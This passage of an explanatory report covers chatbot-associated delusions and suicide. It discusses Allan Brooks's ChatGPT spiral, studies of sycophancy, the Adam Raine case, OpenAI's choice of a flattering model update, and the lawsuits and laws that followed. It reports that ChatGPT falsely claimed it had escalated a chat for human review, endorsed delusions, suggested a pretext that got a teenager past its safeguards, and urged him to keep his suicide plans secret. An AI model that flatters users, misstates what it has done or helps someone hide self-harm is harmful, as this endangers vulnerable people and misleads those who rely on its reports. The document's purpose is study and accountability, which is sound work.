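Hill and Freedman gave excerpts of the conversation to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked each for the next reply. At every point they tested, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

Gemini had helped end the delusion after Brooks gave it the whole story in one message. In the test, it took over a conversation in which the chatbot had already endorsed the theory, which may explain the apparent conflict between the two results. The test therefore shows that other models could continue a spiral, but not that they would have started one.

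The test was also small. Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages, from a conversation of more than 5,000 exchanges, and Hill and Freedman did not report how many replies they compared. They used the companies' interfaces for software developers, which let a tester insert earlier messages. Most people use an app or website, which can behave differently. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues' *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) therefore compares the two, and notes that researchers almost never test the versions people use.

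### Was Brooks ill?

Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, read hundreds of pages of the chat and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She pointed to the long hours, the lack of food and sleep, and the grandiose ideas. Brooks's therapist told the reporters that he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional.

Vasan and the therapist were judging different evidence. Vasan read what Brooks wrote in May, while the therapist first saw him in July, after he had given up the belief. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence. Brooks kept looking for contrary evidence and changed his mind when Gemini supplied some, which supports the therapist on that point but does not rebut Vasan's evidence of mania.

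Vasan also thought it significant that Brooks was using cannabis, which can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. But he smoked more as the conversation became stressful, so his earlier experience does not rule out cannabis as a contributor.

Doctors have not agreed on a name for such episodes. The popular label "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis, refers to psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) prefer "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has established that chatbots cause the symptoms.

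### Steven Adler's analysis

Hill put Brooks in touch with Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, including on safety research. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that when Brooks told ChatGPT to report its own behaviour, it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". A few hours later it told him that the chat was marked for human review as a high-severity incident.

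These claims were false, because ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged a chat. Adler knew how these systems worked, but he found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the ability, according to Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025). The company confirmed that it had not.

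Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He answered that he was making "a serious report of psychological harm". The next reply gave general advice about chatbot errors and suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down. Eventually a support agent acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

Adler then ran Brooks's chats through classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released as part of its research with MIT. They marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique, according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Landymore gives no figures for ordinary chats, so it is unclear how well the classifiers would distinguish a dangerous chat from an ordinary one. Still,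 OpenAI had a way to measure the problem. The company told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the product's responses to people in distress.

### Can agreement alone produce a delusion?

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked whether sycophancy could mislead even a perfectly rational person. Their simulated user is a Bayesian, who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot receives two pieces of evidence and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever best supports the opinion she just stated. In one version, the sycophantic chatbot can also make evidence up.

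Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a formula works, when in fact it does not. With the numbers Chandra and colleagues used, each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of looking favourable if the formula works and a 40% chance if it does not. After one favourable report, her confidence becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6, or 60%.

A second raises it to 69%, and twelve in a row take it above 99%.

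An impartial chatbot would rarely take her that far, because 60% of its reports would be unfavourable. A sycophantic chatbot can, even if it never lies. Whenever she says the formula works, it needs only one favourable item out of two to report, and it will have one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), so most of what she hears supports the false belief. She grows more confident, says more often that the formula works, and so gets more one-sided evidence.

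Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic and free to invent evidence. Limiting the chatbot to true statements and warning the user about sycophancy each reduced the risk, but even together they did not remove it. A warned user was more at risk from selective truths than from inventions, probably because selection is harder to detect.

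The simulation shows that sycophancy alone can mislead someone who has no other source of information, but it does not show that this happened to Brooks. The simulated chatbot supports whatever the user has just said, so it would have endorsed his doubts as readily as his hopes. But ChatGPT argued him out of his doubts more than 50 times, which fits Toner's account of a chatbot staying in a role better than it fits simple agreement.

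### Evidence from other transcripts and newer models

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. A Gemini model labelled the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour. On a sample of 560, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long on average. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already engrossed may have been more likely to write them. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases, and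 encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the study cannot show how often people have similar conversations and come to no harm.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) ran what was in effect a much larger version of Hill and Freedman's replay test. They took 589 excerpts of about 20 messages each from 18 users' chats and had each model write a new reply to every user message. Another model scored the replies for behaviour such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.

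| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour | Facilitating self-harm or violence |
|---|---|---|
| Original chats, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Under 1% |

The original chats score so badly partly because the researchers chose excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o's second attempt, and by that measure OpenAI cut delusional behaviour by about two-thirds. But progress has not been steady, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32.3%. In a separate test with a simulated delusional user, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more restrained, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot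 Safety*.

DelusionEval also supports Toner's point about length. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The test left out memory features, so it may understate the risk in the products people use. The models had to continue conversations that other models had already led astray, and might not have reached that point on their own. Companies have since released newer models than the ones in the table.

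### How common are these crises?

By November 2025, The Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that nine of them were hospitalized and three died. As with the emails Hill received, we can't tell from this count how common such crises are.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, or about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company has validated the figure, and that it does not separate delusions linked to chatbots from other psychosis. OpenAI also did not describe its method in detail or promise regular updates, according to Georgetown Law. Because these signs are rare, even a small error rate could greatly inflate the estimate. If OpenAI's method wrongly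 flagged one user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false cases.

Some people will become psychotic while using ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to it. If one person in 10,000 did so each year, 800 million users would include 80,000 new cases a year, and many of those people might discuss their delusions with the chatbot. Transcripts can show what ChatGPT added to a delusion, but not how many more people became ill than would have without the chatbot. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare heavy users with similar people who rarely use chatbots, or compare rates of illness before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025.

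### Hill's influence on the sycophancy debate

Researchers were worried about sycophancy well before Hill wrote about it. One warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had a test for the problem in 2022. A 2023 Anthropic study found that the systems used to score answers in training sometimes rated well-written flattery above correct answers. The problem became widely known when OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, which was also before Hill's first story on delusions.

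Much of that earlier research concerned wrong answers and biased opinions. Hill's stories gave researchers and policy experts detailed cases of people whose lives sycophancy had upended. A Georgetown Law brief published after her June story set out what OpenAI had known about sycophancy and what it had failed to test. Chandra and colleagues open their paper with Torres's case, cite four of Hill's articles, and use Torres and Brooks as evidence that people can suspect a chatbot of flattery and still keep spiralling.

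Journalists also supplied some of the research data. An early clinical study drew its 17 cases from news articles published between April and June 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), and reporters referred some of the 19 users in the chat-log study, so neither study is a fully independent check on the reporting. Psychiatric records provide a more independent one. Moore and colleagues note that Olsen and colleagues searched a large sample of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

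## Adam Raine's death, OpenAI's decisions and the response since August 2025

Later in August 2025, Hill reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide that April after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. Delusions played no evident part in his death. The Oman Observer reprinted her story as *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*.

Adam had started using GPT-4o for schoolwork around the time a chronic illness led him to switch to online classes. At the end of November 2024 he told it that he felt emotionally numb and saw no meaning in life. ChatGPT replied with sympathy and encouraged him to think about what did matter to him. He also talked to it about politics, philosophy, girls and his family. In January he asked about methods of suicide, and it gave him information.

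Adam's father, Matt, had thought of ChatGPT as a study aid. After Adam died, Matt found the conversations on his son's phone and told Adam's mother, Maria, that Adam had been "best friends with ChatGPT". When she read them, she said, "ChatGPT killed my son."

ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam to tell someone how he felt and often displayed helpline messages, but it also helped him keep his plans secret. He got past its safeguards with a pretext it had suggested. After he attempted suicide in March, it told him how to hide the signs. When he wrote that he wanted his family to discover his plans and stop him, it asked him to keep them hidden and said, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

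OpenAI told Hill that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The admission was serious because the people Hill wrote about had come to harm in long conversations.

A member of OpenAI's safety team told Hill that an earlier version of ChatGPT gave suicidal users a hotline number and otherwise refused to engage. Users found the refusals jarring, and experts advised the company that more dialogue might help, so OpenAI trained ChatGPT to offer resources and keep talking. But ChatGPT could not send someone to check on a user, as a crisis worker can. Shelby Rowe of the Suicide Prevention Resource Center told Hill that people who ask a chatbot for help will get empathy, "but you're not going to get help." Some experts want companies to have staff review worrying chats, which would mean reading people's most private messages.

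Hill did not conclude that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. She wrote that the reasons were impossible to know with certainty, and mentioned his isolation, his medication and the dark books he was reading. Jonathan Singer, a suicide prevention expert at Loyola University Chicago, told her, "It's rarely one thing." She also had less evidence than in Brooks's case, because the Raines declined to share the full transcript with The Times. Her story instead draws on examples that their lawyers had selected for the legal complaint to support their case.

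### How OpenAI chose a more flattering ChatGPT

In November 2025, Hill and her Times colleague Jennifer Valentino-DeVries published an investigation into how ChatGPT had become sycophantic. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

By April 2025 OpenAI was paying close attention to how many people came back to ChatGPT each day or week. Engineers preparing that month's update to GPT-4o built many candidate versions, each trained slightly differently. They picked the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them on some users. The winner was a version called HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily.

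OpenAI then sent HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company called a "vibe check". The team thought HH prolonged conversations too much and praised users too extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway on Friday 25 April because it had done so well on the performance metrics.

Users complained immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to go back to GG, the version from late March. Its staff traced the sycophancy to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Altman acknowledged that GG was sycophantic too, but OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing recent gains in maths, science and coding.

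OpenAI's safety evaluations included no test for sycophancy, and sycophancy improved the A/B test results because people who enjoy flattery come back. Only the Model Behavior team caught the problem, and the company gave the team's judgement less weight than the test results.

HH was the default for only a few days, so GG probably matters more to the cases Hill reported, including those of Torres and Brooks. But neither update explains how Adam Raine came to confide in ChatGPT, because he had already been doing so for about four months when GG came out.

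### Early warnings and the push for growth

OpenAI had seen people become dependent on its technology long before ChatGPT. In 2020 its language model powered Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. When Replika started charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model on eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues argued that adults should be free to use such apps. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

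In autumn 2024, OpenAI and researchers at MIT ran the company's first study of users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and asked 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. The new, more humanlike voice mode made no difference, though the team had expected it to. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, but it suggests that a company trying to increase use should watch its heaviest users closely.

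OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not search conversations for signs of distress. Altman and other executives learned of the strange new conversations with ChatGPT in March 2025 much as Hill did, from users' emails. In May, Annika Schoene, a researcher at Northeastern University, sent OpenAI test results showing that the paid version of ChatGPT would give dangerous information about self-harm, although the free version would not. She had received no reply when Hill wrote about Adam, who had a paid account.

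OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. This is a fair measure for most users, but by the same measure ChatGPT was useful to Brooks, who came back every day for three weeks.

The pressure to grow continued after OpenAI made ChatGPT safer. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs the product, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

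Hill and Valentino-DeVries compare OpenAI's decisions to turning a dial that raised usage and "inadvertently" destabilised some people's minds. They hold the company responsible for what it chose to measure and reward, but don't suggest it meant to hurt anyone.

### What OpenAI changed

| Date | Change to ChatGPT | Relation to Hill's reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Reminders to take a break in long sessions | Seven weeks after her first story on delusions |
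| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default | In development long before |
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls, including alerts about self-harm | Promised on the day the Raines sued and her story appeared |
| October 2025 | Update to recognise distress and calm conversations down | After her stories on Torres, Brooks and Raine |
| January 2026 | Software that estimates age and restricts likely minors | Announced three weeks after the Raine story |
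| February 2026 | GPT-4o removed from ChatGPT | OpenAI said few people still used it |

It is unclear from the dates alone how much of this Hill's reporting caused. OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests when users rebelled against HH in April, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, briefed staff in June on protecting vulnerable users. OpenAI's response is more clearly linked to the Raine case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company published a post promising stronger safeguards on the day the family sued. Its applications chief, Fidji Simo, told employees that in some responses to Adam, safeguards "did not work as intended".

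GPT-4o was hard to retire because some users loved it. When GPT-5 replaced it, people complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and kept it for another six months. In October 2025 Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that customers would soon be able to choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot.

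Outside tests mostly support the claim that GPT-5 was safer. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who had also reviewed Brooks's chats, said GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better and gave advice suited to each condition. But it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation, an important weakness that OpenAI had admitted in August. Wong said the company had since made its safeguards more reliable in long chats. The MIT lab also found a clear improvement in simulated crises, though GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who said they felt addicted to chatbots.

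OpenAI now scans conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm. This could help a teenager like Adam, but searching private material can also harm people when a company misreads it. Hill reported on one such case, in which Google mistook medical photos taken by a father named Mark for abuse.

### The lawsuits

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, in the first known wrongful death case against the company. They had found Adam's chats themselves, so the suit did not result from Hill's reporting. They argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependency. According to their complaint, the company can block users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

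OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that his full chat history showed his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said he told the chatbot that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The first point fits Hill's report that ChatGPT often recommended help, but it does not rebut the claim that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking it at crucial moments. A history of suicidal thoughts also does not rule out that the chatbot made them worse. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so it need not be the only cause.

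Seven more suits followed in November 2025. In four, families sued over a relative's death, and in the other three, Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin sued over harm to themselves. Brooks identifies GPT-4o as the defective product in his amended complaint, published by Tech Justice Law (2025), a group representing many of the plaintiffs.

In February 2026, a judge combined these seven cases with the Raines' and four others for joint management. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also paused all 12 until a judge could take over the group. OpenAI supported the move. The Raines opposed it, as did the bank suing for the estate of Suzanne Adams. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him.

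By July the group included about two dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The group had grown to 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None of the suits appears to have reached a trial, settlement or ruling on the merits. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families that day as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

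The families' lawsuits depend heavily on whether the court considers ChatGPT a product or a service. Under strict product liability, the families would have to prove that ChatGPT was defective and caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the families can still sue for negligence, which is harder to prove.

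The plaintiffs have one encouraging precedent from May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's app as a product and let a mother's suit over her 14-year-old son's death proceed. That case will not produce a verdict, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several similar ones (Fortune, 2026). The companies did not disclose the terms.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They present sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to make them dependent. The states may find their case easier to win than the families will, because a claim of deceptive marketing does not generally require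 proof that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

### Companion-chatbot laws

New York passed the first of the main state laws in May 2025, a month before Hill's first story on delusions, and it took effect that November. The law requires companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Companies must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

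California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced it a year earlier, so it too was under way before Hill's chatbot investigations. Companies must publish a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must tell users that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

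In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, how they test the effects of AI companions on children. Matt Raine testified to a Senate panel the same month. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages.

The state laws' main safeguards would probably not have been enough in the cases Hill reported. Adam repeatedly received referrals to crisis services, and Brooks always knew he was talking to software. Neither law limits sycophancy or requires companies to test their chatbots in conversations as long as theirs.
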